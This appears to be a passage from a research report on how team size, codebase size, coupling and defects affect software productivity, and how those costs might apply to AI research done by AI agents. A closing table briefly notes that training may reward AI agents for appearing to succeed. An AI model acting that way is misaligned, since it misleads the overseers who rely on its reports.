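Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, reported that open-source projects had more commits per developer when more developers were active, the opposite of what Brooks's law would suggest. They divided the histories of 164 projects, with between 5 and 1,678 contributors each, into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in each window with the number of active developers. On average, commits grew as the number of developers to the power 4/3. By this formula, twice as many developers would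 make about 2.5 times as many commits, and ten times as many would make about 22 times as many.

They offered two explanations. One commit may prompt others, for instance when a developer spots a bug in new code and fixes it. Or a few exceptional people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. As a rough check, the inequality they measured among contributors to the Apache web server implies that exceptional people alone would produce an exponent of about 1.1, well below the 1.5 they found for the project. Any part of the effect that does come from exceptional people would probably not carry over well to a workforce of copies of one AI model.

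The effect was also weaker in large projects. Periods with an exponent above 1 became more common as projects grew to about 33 contributors, and were much rarer beyond that size. Sornette and colleagues acknowledged that the projects they studied had survived and done well.

### The Ringelmann effect and co-editing networks

In a 2016 study of 58 popular GitHub projects with more than 30,000 developers in total, Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer found that output per developer falls as teams grow. Psychologists call this the Ringelmann effect, after a French agricultural engineer who noticed that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard when more people pull with them.

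Scholtes and his colleagues measured output weekly, mainly by edit distance. They defined the team as everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days, because a developer inactive for longer has less than a 10% chance of returning. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply by Maillart and Sornette (2019, first circulated in 2016), reports that edited characters per team member scaled as team size to the power −0.86, and commits per member as team size to the power −0.75. Total output then grows as team size to the power 0.14 or 0.25, so a team ten times larger would produce only 1.4 times the edited characters, or 1.8 times the commits.

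Much of this steep decline comes from counting inactive developers as team members. A volunteer who commits once in March still counts in November. When Scholtes and his colleagues divided output by the number of developers active in the same week, the slopes were only −0.36 for edits and −0.24 for commits. These slopes are shallower by about 0.5, which implies that the number of active developers grew roughly as the square root of team size, so a team ten times as large had about three times as many people active in a given week. AI systems that a company pays to run would not become inactive in this way.

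Even among active developers, output per person was lower in larger teams. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019) discusses two possible reasons: people may try less hard in a big group, or they may lose time coordinating. AI systems can also lose time coordinating, though they have no obvious equivalent of lost motivation.

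To look for signs of coordination, Scholtes and his colleagues drew a co-editing network for each project, linking one developer to another whenever the first changed a line that the second was the last to edit. If the number of links grows faster than the number of developers, each developer has more colleagues' work to take into account. Links grew faster than developers in all the projects where output per member fell steeply, but across the whole sample, growth in links was only loosely related to the decline in output.

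The two extreme cases among the large projects fit the argument about modularity. In *specs*, a collection of thousands of small files describing separate software packages, output per member hardly fell as the team grew, with a slope of −0.12. In *zf2*, a web framework with much more integrated code and strict rules on testing, the slope was −1.9. Taken literally, a slope of −1.9 means that ten times the team would produce an eighth as much in total. Newcomers seem unlikely to have reduced output that much. The framework may have needed fewer changes as it matured, while its list of contributors kept growing.

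Real networks also have far fewer links than the maximum of n(n−1)/2. Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer compared igraph, an open-source package for analysing networks, with a commercial project on which 84 developers had worked over the years. In a typical year, an igraph developer edited the code of one or two others, compared with four to eight for a developer on the commercial project. In *Evolutionary Trends of Developer Coordination* (2015), Joblin, Apel and Mauerer followed 18 large open-source projects, some for more than 20 years. Developers needed to coordinate with more people over time, but apparently only up to a limit, and a very small core of developers bore most of the burden.

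### The reply, and why the definition of a team matters

Maillart and Sornette argued that the two findings mostly concern different projects. In their sample, 134 of the 164 projects had fewer than 50 developers, whereas Scholtes and his colleagues had deliberately chosen bigger projects. Maillart and Sornette also narrowed their claim, writing that output grows faster than the team up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and roughly in proportion to it beyond that.

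The two groups also disagreed about commits. Scholtes and his colleagues objected that n active developers must, by definition, make at least n commits, so the total cannot grow more slowly than the number of developers. Maillart and Sornette gave a counterexample in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86, only 2.7 times as many. But their example works only up to 100 developers, where the least active one makes a single commit. Every developer added after that makes at least one commit, so counting commits does limit how steep a decline in output per developer a study can find.

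Who counts as a team member probably matters more. The table gives invented figures for one project at two stages.

| | When small | When large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers who committed in the past 295 days | 10 | 100 |
| Developers who committed this week | 4 | 16 |
| Commits this week | 20 | 120 |
| Commits per developer active this week | 5 | 7.5 |
| Commits per developer active in the past 295 days | 2 | 1.2 |

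Commits have grown sixfold while the number of developers active this week has grown fourfold, which gives an exponent of 1.3 and means that commits per developer have risen with team size. If developers are counted over 295 days instead, the team has grown tenfold, so the exponent is 0.8 and commits per developer have fallen.

A short measurement window can make output per developer appear to rise with team size even when the team has not grown. Suppose a ten-person team has two members active in a quiet week, making one commit each, and eight active in the week before a release, making three each. The number of active developers rises fourfold and the number of commits twelvefold, which gives an exponent of about 1.8, but only because the deadline brought more of the team to work and made each of them busier.

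### Millions of small groups

In *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019), Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues studied far more projects than either side had. They counted pushes, which are uploads of one or more commits, by 2 million GitHub users in the first three months of 4.7 million repositories (each the stored files and history of one project). They excluded groups of more than 20 because these made up only 0.006% of the total. Pushes per member grew as group size to the power 0.28, so total pushes grew as group size to the power 1.28. On average, a member of a pair made about 15 pushes, and a member of a group of ten made about 22.

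By that formula, ten times as many developers would make 19 times as many pushes. But the gain faded above about ten members, so the figure describes growth from one person to ten much better than growth from ten to a hundred.

Many users belonged to several groups, so Murić and colleagues could compare the same person across groups of different sizes. In groups of one to six, a person made about four more pushes for each extra member. In groups of 15 to 20, the increase was less than one push, an estimate based on only 149 users. The comparison is good evidence that large groups do not just attract busier people, but weaker evidence that working in a group makes anyone more efficient. People may give more time to their most promising projects, which others are also likely to join. Group members also have a reason to push more often than someone working alone, since their colleagues need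 the latest version.

### A sample balanced by team size

Most GitHub projects are tiny, so a random sample contains very few large teams. For *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) therefore sorted projects into ten classes of team size, from 2 to 1,711 developers, and sampled from each. They started with 125 million repositories and discarded nearly 99% as personal, inactive, copied or not software. The final 201 projects together had more than 100,000 developers and 3 million commits. For each 42-week period, they counted everyone who had contributed code and calculated output per person in eight ways, including commits, lines, edited characters and changes in the complexity of the code.

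Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures, with slopes from −0.20 to −0.34. Total output therefore grew as team size to the power 0.66 to 0.80, so ten times the developers would produce 4.6 to 6.3 times as much. If everyone's hours stayed the same, this would imply a cost exponent of 1.25 to 1.5, higher than in most of the industry records. At the same rate, 1,000 times the developers would produce about 95 to 250 times as much, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

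The paper's preferred estimate is steeper, with output per member falling by 22% to 30% when a team doubles. At that rate, ten times the developers would produce only 3 to 4.4 times as much. The estimate comes from comparing teams whose members edit the code of a similar number of colleagues and work on other people's code about equally often. But these patterns change when a team grows tenfold, and a developer who writes more code will touch the code of more colleagues. The estimate that doesn't adjust for these patterns therefore seems more useful for predicting what extra people would add.

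Gote and colleagues also suggested why earlier studies might have found gains from size. Developers who edit the code of many colleagues tend to produce more, and bigger teams have more such developers, up to a size of about 50. A sample of mostly small teams can therefore show output per person rising with team size even if it falls among teams with the same co-editing pattern, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

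Their results also point to a mechanism, since teams whose members mostly edited other people's code produced less per person. A separate study of six projects and 1.2 million commits also found that developers are less productive on code that others wrote. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones may face unfamiliar code all the time, whether it works alone or with a million others. If so, the loss of productivity would be large from the start but would not grow with the workforce, so it would not slow acceleration.

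### Measurement biases on both sides

In 2024, Gut and Goldman applied Sornette's and Scholtes's methods to each other's data, and each method mostly reproduced its own side's result. With Sornette's method, output grew faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, output grew more slowly than the team in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's sample. The difference between small and large projects therefore does not fully explain the dispute.

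They found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues had fitted a slope to each 250-day period and averaged only the slopes that differed significantly from zero. A period in which output barely rose with the number of developers has a slope near zero, so this filter tended to discard evidence against their conclusion. Without the filter, the average exponent for a project was about 15% lower. An exponent of 4/3 would fall to about 1.14, so ten times the developers would make about 14 times as many commits instead of 22.

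The method Scholtes and colleagues used was sensitive to how projects begin. A developer who has worked in private for a year may upload everything in the first week, which looks like very high output from a team of one. When Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days, the number of Scholtes's projects in which output grew faster than in proportion to team size rose from none to 11 of 57.

These corrections removed only about half of the disagreement. Across both samples, about 85% of projects still showed faster-than-proportional growth under the corrected Sornette method, compared with about 37% under the corrected Scholtes method. Gut and Goldman did not test how the results changed with the length of the window for counting team members. The invented example suggests that window length could explain much of the remaining disagreement. The choice between commits and edited characters probably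 explains less, because the eight measures that Gote and colleagues compared were strongly correlated.

The table gives the exponents as the studies first reported them, converted to total output.

| Study | Sample | Output measured | Exponent | Output from 10 times the developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sornette and colleagues | 164 projects | commits in 5 days | 1.33 | 22 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 58 projects | characters edited in 7 days | 0.14 | 1.4 times |
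| Murić and colleagues | 4.7 million repositories, groups up to 20 | pushes in first 3 months | 1.28 | 19 times |
| Gote and colleagues | 201 projects | eight measures over 42 weeks | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times |

The figures from Gote and colleagues deserve the most weight for teams of more than about 20, because their sample covers the full range of sizes and they counted people and output over the same period. For smaller teams, there is reasonable evidence of some gain from size, although longer hours might explain it.

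### What project histories cannot show

None of these studies assigned developers to projects. Volunteers tend to join projects that are already thriving, so growth in the team can look like the cause of high output when it may be the result. Famous projects also attract many people who fix one small thing and leave, which lowers output per person without slowing anyone else down. These two biases work in opposite directions, and the data don't show which is larger.

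Commits and edited characters are also poor measures of value. Maillart and Sornette point out that a tiny edit can close a serious security hole. Each change to a large project often needs more testing and review, partly because more people depend on the result. Developers on large projects may therefore change fewer lines per week and still do more valuable work. The problem would be worse in AI research, since a short change to a training method can matter more than a thousand lines of supporting code.

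## Defects, structure and age in large codebases

Neither the industry records nor the open-source histories isolate the effect of the existing codebase. Programmers who complain about large codebases usually mean one of three things: a larger program has more defects, it has more defects per line, or each change to it takes more work. The first is almost certainly true, but it does not imply a diseconomy of scale. If a program is ten times as long and has ten times the defects, repairs take the same work per line. The other two would imply a diseconomy, but the evidence for them is much more mixed.

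The number of defects is easily confused with defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines. Suppose a program has eight modules of 100 lines with one defect each, and two modules of 1,000 lines with four defects each. The two large modules contain half of the defects but 71% of the code, so their density is 4, compared with 10 in the small modules. The Foresight Institute's *do the math* describes nearly confusing the two measures. Its writer read that the largest 20% of programs in Eclipse, a programming tool, held over 60% of the bugs, and began a post on the dangers of big systems before going back to check how much more error-prone the big ones were.

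### Defects in large and small modules

In the late 1990s, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson examined two releases of a telephone switching system at Ericsson. A fifth of the modules, with 30% of the code, contained about 60% of the defects found before release. In one release, a tenth of the modules, with 12% of the code, contained all the defects found after release. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a summary of the study, concludes that a module's length predicts its number of defects reasonably well but its defect density very poorly.

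*A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated the original study's analysis on five releases of another Ericsson system. Contrary to the original study, it and an earlier replication found that defects persisted in the same modules. In the original study, modules with many defects in testing had almost none in later use, which suggested that a high count might reflect thorough testing more than bad code. The replications agreed with the original study that size explains little. Across their eight projects, the correlation between a module's length and its number of defects ranged from 0.05 to 0.62, so length explained at most about 40% of the variation and sometimes almost none.

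In four of the five releases, modules of more than 20,000 lines had the lowest defect density, between 0.5 and 1.1 defects per 1,000 lines, while modules under 5,000 lines had 3.4 to 4.8. The sample exaggerates this gap because Galinac Grbac and colleagues included only modules with at least one reported defect. A 500-line module with one defect has a density of 2, but 500-line modules with no defects are missing from the sample.

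Similar findings led some researchers to propose that modules have an ideal size, though their estimates ranged from a few dozen lines to 877. El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, traced much of the evidence to an arithmetical effect. Defect density is the number of defects divided by size, so it will tend to fall as size rises even if the number of defects is unrelated to size. They showed that the same method makes light smoking look deadlier than heavy smoking, because lung cancer deaths per pack smoked are highest among the lightest smokers. They also looked for a size threshold beyond which defects become more common, and found none in three systems with 326 classes (the modules of an object-oriented program).

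Koru, El Emam and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of relative defect proneness*, avoided the problem by directly estimating how a class's rate of defect fixes depends on its length. In ten programs from the KOffice suite, the rate grew in proportion to length raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.84, so a class ten times as long had 2.6 to 7 times as many fixes, but fewer per line. *An Investigation into the Functional Form of the Size-Defect Relationship* extends the finding to four other products, including Eclipse and the Mozilla web browser.

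An exponent of 0.6 implies that ten classes of 100 lines have 2.5 times as many defects in total as one class of 1,000 lines. These studies compared existing classes and did not split any, so they don't show that splitting a class would add defects. Koru and El Emam (2010) found that small modules have more coupling for their size, which is a likely reason for the pattern. A programmer who splits a class badly turns connections inside it into connections between classes, which are easier to overlook.

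These results also don't show how defect density changes with the size of a whole program. If a program grows by adding modules of the usual length, each with the usual number of defects, its total defects grow in proportion to its size, whatever the exponent for single modules. Density rises only if the new modules make the rest of the program more error-prone, for instance because programmers must keep track of more connections.

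### Defects in whole systems

The consultant Capers Jones, whose figures for whole systems are widely quoted, gave a 50% failure rate for systems of about 10,000 function points, or 500,000 Java statements, in *Software Quality Metrics* (Jones, 2012). He also estimated that almost half the money spent on such a system over 25 years goes on finding and fixing bugs. Kelly (2011), in notes on one of Jones's books, reports that developers of packages above 100,000 function points usually remove less than 90% of the defects.

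*Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (2021) gives a range of 95% to 99% for the share of defects removed by teams that combine inspections, automatic analysis and testing. It works through a case with five defects per function point. Removing 95% of those defects leaves 0.25 per function point and removing 90% leaves 0.5, so a drop of five percentage points doubles the number of defects that reach users.

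It is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. The consultancy DevelopSense objected that Jones did not make clear in a presentation what he meant by a program's "defect potential" or where he got his figures for it. Projects also fail for reasons other than defects, and large projects tend to be more ambitious as well as longer.

Measuring defects per line of code adds a further difficulty, as Jones himself pointed out. In his example, a program takes 2,000 lines in C and has 65 defects, while the same program takes 1,000 lines in Java and has 50. The Java version has fewer defects but a higher density, with 50 per thousand lines compared with 32.5 for the C version. Comparisons between large and small systems can easily go wrong for this reason if the systems are in different languages.

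Data from QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, show the opposite trend from Jones's. The average defect density in its mostly standalone projects fell as the projects grew, and fell even more clearly when QSM counted unmodified code as part of a project's size. Some of this decline may not be real. *Predicting software defect potentials* reports that users discover a smaller share of the defects in a large application because they use fewer of its features. If users find 80% of the defects in a small program and 40% in a large one, the small program will appear to have twice the defect density of the large one even if their true densities are equal.

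Differences between projects can also hide a modest effect of size. Defect densities at the same stage of testing varied by up to a factor of four across the five Ericsson releases, even though the releases belonged to one system. Larger systems might have slightly more or slightly fewer defects per line than small ones, and the available data could hardly show which.

### Coupling and architecture

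Structure has larger and more consistent effects than length. IfSQ's *Analyzing Error-Prone System Structure* summarises a 1991 study by Richard Selby and Victor Basili, who compared the coupling of 450 routines with their cohesion, meaning how closely each routine's parts belong together. The routines with the most coupling relative to cohesion had seven times as many errors as those with the least. A routine with low cohesion could cost 20 times as much to fix as a highly cohesive one, whereas the cost differed by a factor of 2.4 between routines longer and shorter than 143 lines.

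Alan MacCormack and his colleagues developed a measure of coupling for whole systems called propagation cost, which is the share of all files that a change to an average file could affect, directly or through a chain of dependencies. In a system of 1,000 files with a propagation cost of 10%, a change can reach 100 files. If the system grows to 100,000 files and its propagation cost stays at 10%, a change can reach 10,000 files and is far harder to check. But if the designers keep the reach of a change at 100 files, the propagation cost falls to 0.1% and checking is no harder than before.

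Most real systems seem to have a heavily connected part. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2013) mapped the dependencies in 1,286 releases of 17 applications. Between 70% and 80% had a core, a single large group of files that all depend on one another, surrounded by a looser periphery. The size of the core varied widely even among systems that did the same job, so a program's job does not determine how interconnected its files are.

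In his doctoral thesis, *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, Daniel Sturtevant measured the harmful effects of such a core in eight versions of one software company's product. He sorted the product's files by their place in the network of dependencies. DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity* gives the differences in defects between these groups.

| Kind of file | Connections | Defects, relative to peripheral files |
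| --- | --- | --- |
| Peripheral | few in either direction | 1 |
| Utility | many files depend on it | 1.5 times |
| Control | it depends on many files | 2.4 times |
| Core | part of the large group of mutually dependent files | 3.4 times |

Across the product, differences in architectural complexity could account for a threefold difference in defect density, a 50% drop in developers' productivity and a tenfold difference in staff turnover. The drop in productivity is the most useful for the question of scale, because it concerns the effort of changing existing code. A 50% drop doubles the effort per line. With a scaling exponent of 1.1, a program would have to become about a thousand times as long to have the same effect.

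Module length probably doesn't explain the threefold difference in defect density. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) note in *Does class size matter?* that researchers have generally accepted for 20 years that class size affects the prediction of defects, but longer modules tend to have fewer defects per line. A more serious doubt is that a program's hardest functions may naturally end up in its core, and they would be difficult to write and change under any architecture. All the measurements also come from one company. Still, the effect is in the same direction for all three outcomes, and even if its true size were half as large, it would matter more than most of the estimated effects of size.

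### Organisation and defects

The structure of the organisation may matter as well as the structure of the code. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested Brooks's claim that organisational structure strongly affects quality. For each component of Microsoft's Windows Vista, they took measures including how many engineers had worked on it, how many of those had left, and how widely responsibility for it was spread through the company. They then tried to predict which components would fail after release. In the table, precision is the share of components flagged as likely to fail that did fail, and recall is the share of failing components that were flagged.

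| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisational structure | 86% | 84% |
| Amount of recent change to the code | 79% | 80% |
| Complexity of the code | 79% | 66% |
| Dependencies between components | 74% | 70% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 84% | 54% |

Organisational measures predicted failures best, but they didn't beat measures of recent change by a wide margin. Good prediction is also weak evidence of a cause, because here too the hardest components may get the most engineers. The accuracy of the predictions doesn't show how many failures the company would have avoided by organising the work differently.

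Physical distance between engineers seems to matter less. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) compared Vista components built at several sites with components built at one, and found a negligible difference in failures after release. If organisation does cause defects, the likely reason is that too many people work on the same code with only partial knowledge of it. This fits Gote and colleagues' finding that developers are less productive when they mostly edit other people's work.

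### Lehman's laws and the growth of Linux

Old codebases also have a poor reputation. Starting in the 1970s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman proposed laws, eventually eight, to describe how software changes over its lifetime. Under these laws, a program in use must keep changing or become less useful, it must keep growing to satisfy its users, and its complexity rises unless people work to reduce it. They also predict that quality declines without such work and that the pace of development stays fairly steady.

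Władysław Turski expressed the effect on growth as a formula in which the number of modules added in each release is proportional to 1/size². If every release takes the same effort, adding a module takes four times as much effort when the system is twice as large. The total effort needed to reach a given size then grows as the cube of the size, a scaling exponent of 3, which is far higher than any in the industry records.

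The Linux operating system kernel was a natural test of Lehman's laws because it was large and its whole history was public. It had grown faster than linearly for several years and passed two million lines, although Godfrey and Tu had expected its growth to slow as it became bigger and more complex. Godfrey and Tu (2001), in *Growth, evolution, and structural change in open source software*, reported that several other open-source systems also appeared to break some of these laws.

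Linux's growth is strong evidence against an inevitable slowdown, but weaker evidence about how much effort growth takes, since Linux gained many developers as it grew. Even so, by Turski's formula, the kernel would have needed four times as many developers each time it doubled in size just to keep adding lines at a constant rate. The kernel's structure probably helped a great deal. Much of it consists of drivers, which operate particular devices and depend on the kernel's interfaces far more than on one another, so developers can add a driver without knowing the rest of the kernel.

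Neamtiu, Xie and Chen later tested all eight laws on 705 releases of nine open-source projects, with a combined history of 108 years, and found that only continuing change and continuing growth held in every project. The other six laws, including rising complexity, failed in some projects or had results that depended on how one defined them. The law of rising complexity is especially hard to test because it exempts programs that people work to simplify, so a defender of the law can attribute any fall in complexity to such work.

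Older code can have fewer defects for its size. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite work by Thomas Ostrand and Elaine Weyuker in which defect density tended to fall as a system matured, and another study in which reused modules had lower defect densities than new ones. Users and testers have had longer to find the defects in old code. An old codebase is therefore not necessarily bad, though it may have been designed for purposes that have since changed.

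### Google's single repository

Google keeps nearly all its code in one repository, which makes it a good test of how large a shared codebase can become. Laforge (2016), in *Billions of lines of code in a single repository, SRSLY?*, described 25,000 developers working on nine million source files containing two billion lines, a thousand times the size of the Linux kernel that Godfrey and Tu studied. According to Engadget's *Google's codebase is ludicrously huge for good reason* (2015), Google's Rachel Potvin said that the repository's size and rate of change were increasing, and called the curve exponential.

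Google reached this size by investing in tools. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* describes the company's custom version-control system and its software for finding errors, cleaning up code and streamlining review. In a presentation based on that article, MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues report 16,000 changes a day by people and 24,000 by automated systems. Each developer thus made about two changes every three days, which suggests that the size of the codebase had not brought development to a halt.

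Sharing code also saves work directly, because when a programmer improves a line in a shared library, every service that uses the library gets the improvement. A single mistake can reach many services in the same way, which is presumably part of the reason Google spends so much on automatic checks.

The repository holds Google's many products, though, rather than one program, and a developer working on maps can ignore most of the code for email. That makes it much easier to manage than two billion lines that depend closely on one another. The figures also don't include how much work a typical change took when the repository was a tenth of the size, or how much labour went into the tools. They show that a company can keep a very large codebase growing rapidly, but not that each change still takes as little work as before.

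### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Even a perfectly structured codebase seems bound to need more upkeep as it grows. If one programmer can maintain 100,000 lines, a thousand programmers who add code and never delete any will eventually have 100 million lines, and maintaining them will take all their time. Growth then stops without any diseconomy of scale, since each line takes no more work to maintain than before. This ceiling rises in proportion to the workforce, so it would be a problem for a team of fixed size with an ageing codebase, but much less of one for a workforce that grows faster than its code.

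Most of the extra effort per change looks avoidable in principle, because it comes from coupling, which varies widely among systems that do the same job. Even the mild diseconomy of scale in COCOMO II is probably due in part to bad structure, since the model's exponent is lower for projects with a sound architecture. But maintaining good structure means reorganising the code as its purpose changes, and a team in a hurry tends to put that off.

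Some changes still cross every boundary, such as replacing a basic data format that the whole codebase uses. Suppose that 1% of changes are of this kind and their cost grows in proportion to the size of the codebase, while all other changes cost the same at any size. The average cost of a change then rises by only 9% when the codebase becomes ten times as large, but it doubles at a hundred times the size and is 11 times as high at a thousand times. Changes that add little to the cost of ordinary projects could therefore account for most of the cost of very large ones, unless tools can make the same edit everywhere at once. Google's automated systems already made more changes in a day than its developers did.

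## Which parts of AI research these costs could reach

AI research includes a lot of work other than programming, and its programs range from a few hundred lines to more than a million. The problems that come with a program's size could therefore be serious in some parts of AI research and nearly irrelevant in others.

Experiments need the least code. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve a 630-line training program in a test. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another Karpathy program, which covers every stage of building a small chat model, from training to a web page for users, in about 8,000 lines. Infrastructure needs far more code. *Mini-SGLang* (LMSYS, 2025) reports nearly 300,000 lines of Python in SGLang, which runs finished models for users. *Flashlight* (2022) reports about 1.8 million lines in the core of PyTorch, the library that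 most AI researchers build on. AI companies rarely publish their own codebases, which may be larger still.

| Part of the work | Size of the code | Coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas: choosing what to try and interpreting results | Little or none | Loose, unless one idea needs the result of another |
| Experiment code | Hundreds to thousands of lines | Loose, since each researcher can change a private copy |
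| Training infrastructure, which spreads a run over many chips | Up to millions of lines, with libraries | Often tight |
| Serving infrastructure, which runs finished models | Hundreds of thousands of lines | Moderate |
| Data pipelines, which collect, filter and mix training data | No good public figure | Tight, mostly through the data |
| Evaluation | Often short for a single test | Loose between tests, but every comparison depends on them |
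| Combining many changes in one model | Often a few lines per change | Very tight, since all the changes affect the same model |

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public history of research on a small program comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest models have thousands of times as many. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes each record as a single training script. These scripts derive from *train_gpt2.py*, which had 863 lines.

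METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026 (METR 2026). *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg 2026) lists the later records and describes Brunborg's own, which is the last in the table.

| Date | Training time | Speedup since May 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 times |
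| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 times |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's record | 39.9 seconds | 68 times |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 times |

The training time halved about every two months until January 2025, then about every eleven months until March 2026, then about every two months again. The last period should have been the slowest if growing complexity had been holding the contributors back, but the pace seems to have followed the supply of good ideas. METR found that the early contributors mostly caught up with published research. Brunborg's record came largely from a single idea. Idle processors built a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training data, and the model received the most common ones as hints.

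This is weak evidence about cost, because nobody logged the hours spent on each record, and both the contributors and their AI tools changed over time. The last record may also be a special case, because a small model that trains for a few seconds sees most phrases rarely or never and so gains a lot from a lookup table. A model that trains on trillions of tokens would probably gain less.

Some speedrun results carry over to larger models. Muon, a method for updating the weights during training, came out of the contest, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. According to figures for nanochat quoted in Willison (2026), the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell from about $43,000 to $73, and many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun's code.

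The scripts also depend on much larger programs. One record came solely from upgrading PyTorch, and another contributor got a 30% speedup by switching to a newly released PyTorch feature. If work on large libraries became less efficient as they grew, research on small scripts would lose some of these gains too.

### More capable models without longer programs

A conventional program usually gains abilities because someone writes more code. A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, so the same short script can produce a weak or a strong model, depending on the data and computing power. Cerebras' *Introducing gigaGPT* (2023) describes a 565-line program that trains models with more than 100 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the program it was based on could handle.

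However, the program is short because the computers Cerebras sells have unusually large memory. On ordinary chips, a model with more than a few billion parameters runs out of memory, so programmers must write code to split it up. Part of the complexity has therefore moved into the hardware. Karpathy also conceded that automating research at a leading company is "a lot more complex at scale of course".

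Large gains in efficiency can also require little new code. A post in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI argues that most software progress may have come from better data and from a handful of changes whose benefits grow with the computing power used. One of those changes, Chinchilla rebalancing, trains a smaller model on more data with the same computing power, which a programmer can do by editing a few numbers. The evidence is shaky because the main study extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times as large. If the argument is right, though, data pipelines matter far more than the length of training programs.

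### Hidden technical debt

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explained in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why machine-learning systems at Google were quick to build but expensive to maintain. Technical debt is work that a team puts off to move faster, which makes later changes harder. The researchers suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, and the rest glue code that moves data into and out of general-purpose packages.

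They also described a kind of coupling that Parnas's information hiding can't remove. A model mixes all its inputs and settings, so changing one alters the effect of the others, a principle they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if one team corrects a badly scaled input, another team's model that had learned to compensate for the error will make worse predictions. This can happen even when the two teams' code isn't connected, and a compiler would give no warning.

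Code left over from old experiments causes a similar problem. Researchers can easily test a new method by adding an optional branch to the main program, but the leftover branches can interact. Ten branches that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

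The paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how fast these costs grow with size. Its examples also depend on many hand-picked input signals, whereas language models learn mostly from text, so some of the problems have probably shrunk. But the effect of one training setting still depends on the rest, and data pipelines still need a lot of supporting code.

More recent figures are available for training infrastructure. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on a framework of the same name, compares how many lines programmers must change in different frameworks to add a feature. For one common feature, the number in two widely used rivals can grow with the number of modules times the number of variants of the feature, so doubling both would quadruple that number. Another estimate is that a change that takes over 200 lines for one model would take at least 4,000 across 20 versions. Even the framework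 that *TorchTitan* (2024) presents as compact and modular needed 240 lines for one addition.

AXLearn's developers had an interest in making rivals look clumsy, but their examples show a real diseconomy of scale for human programmers. This diseconomy would affect AI agents less. At roughly ten tokens a line, writing 4,000 repetitive lines takes about 40,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what a model uses in the eight-hour research test that Chan and colleagues cite. Testing all the versions would probably take more resources than writing them.

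### Combining many changes in one model

The coupling that Sculley and colleagues described matters most when a company combines many researchers' work in one model. Suppose ten teams each find a change that improves training efficiency by 5%. If the effects are independent, the ten changes together improve efficiency by 63%. If some of the changes duplicate or interfere with one another, the gain could be far smaller, even though the code merges without conflict.

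Testing every combination of ten changes takes 1,024 training runs. Testing the full set and then leaving out one change at a time takes only eleven, but it can mislead. If two changes do the same job, removing only one of them makes no difference, so both look useless.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 runs in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer (the method for updating the weights) and related settings. The agents kept adding components, rarely tried removing any, and poorly understood how they interacted. Thorough pruning improved one result by only about 20 steps out of roughly 2,950, so the failure to prune did little harm in this case. The best of the newer models in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* needed only 2,726 steps.

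A hundred changes would have many more possible interactions than ten. Extra agents could propose which combinations to test, but running the tests takes computing power. This part of research could therefore have a steep diseconomy of scale that more labour would do little to relieve.

### Do AI workers share the causes of human scaling costs?

Much of the evidence on large teams reflects human limits that AI workers may not have. The table lists the main causes and adds one that is mostly new with AI.

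| Cause | Why AI workers might avoid it | Why they might not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training newcomers | A company can start as many trained copies as its chips can run | A copy may begin each task knowing nothing about the codebase |
| Slow communication | Agents exchange long documents in seconds | Every message takes tokens to read |
| Limited memory | Agents can keep detailed notes and search them | A model can take in only so much text at once, and notes omit things |
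| Staff turnover | A model doesn't resign | What an agent learned in a task can vanish when the task ends |
| Conflicting incentives | Agents have no careers or budgets to protect | Training may reward them for appearing to succeed |
| Reviewing others' work | Reviewers are always available | Agents produce more to review, and people may still have to approve it |
| Integration testing | Many tests can run at once | Tests need chips, and some need a full training run |
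| Errors common to all copies | One correction can reach every copy | A reviewer may miss the same errors the author made |

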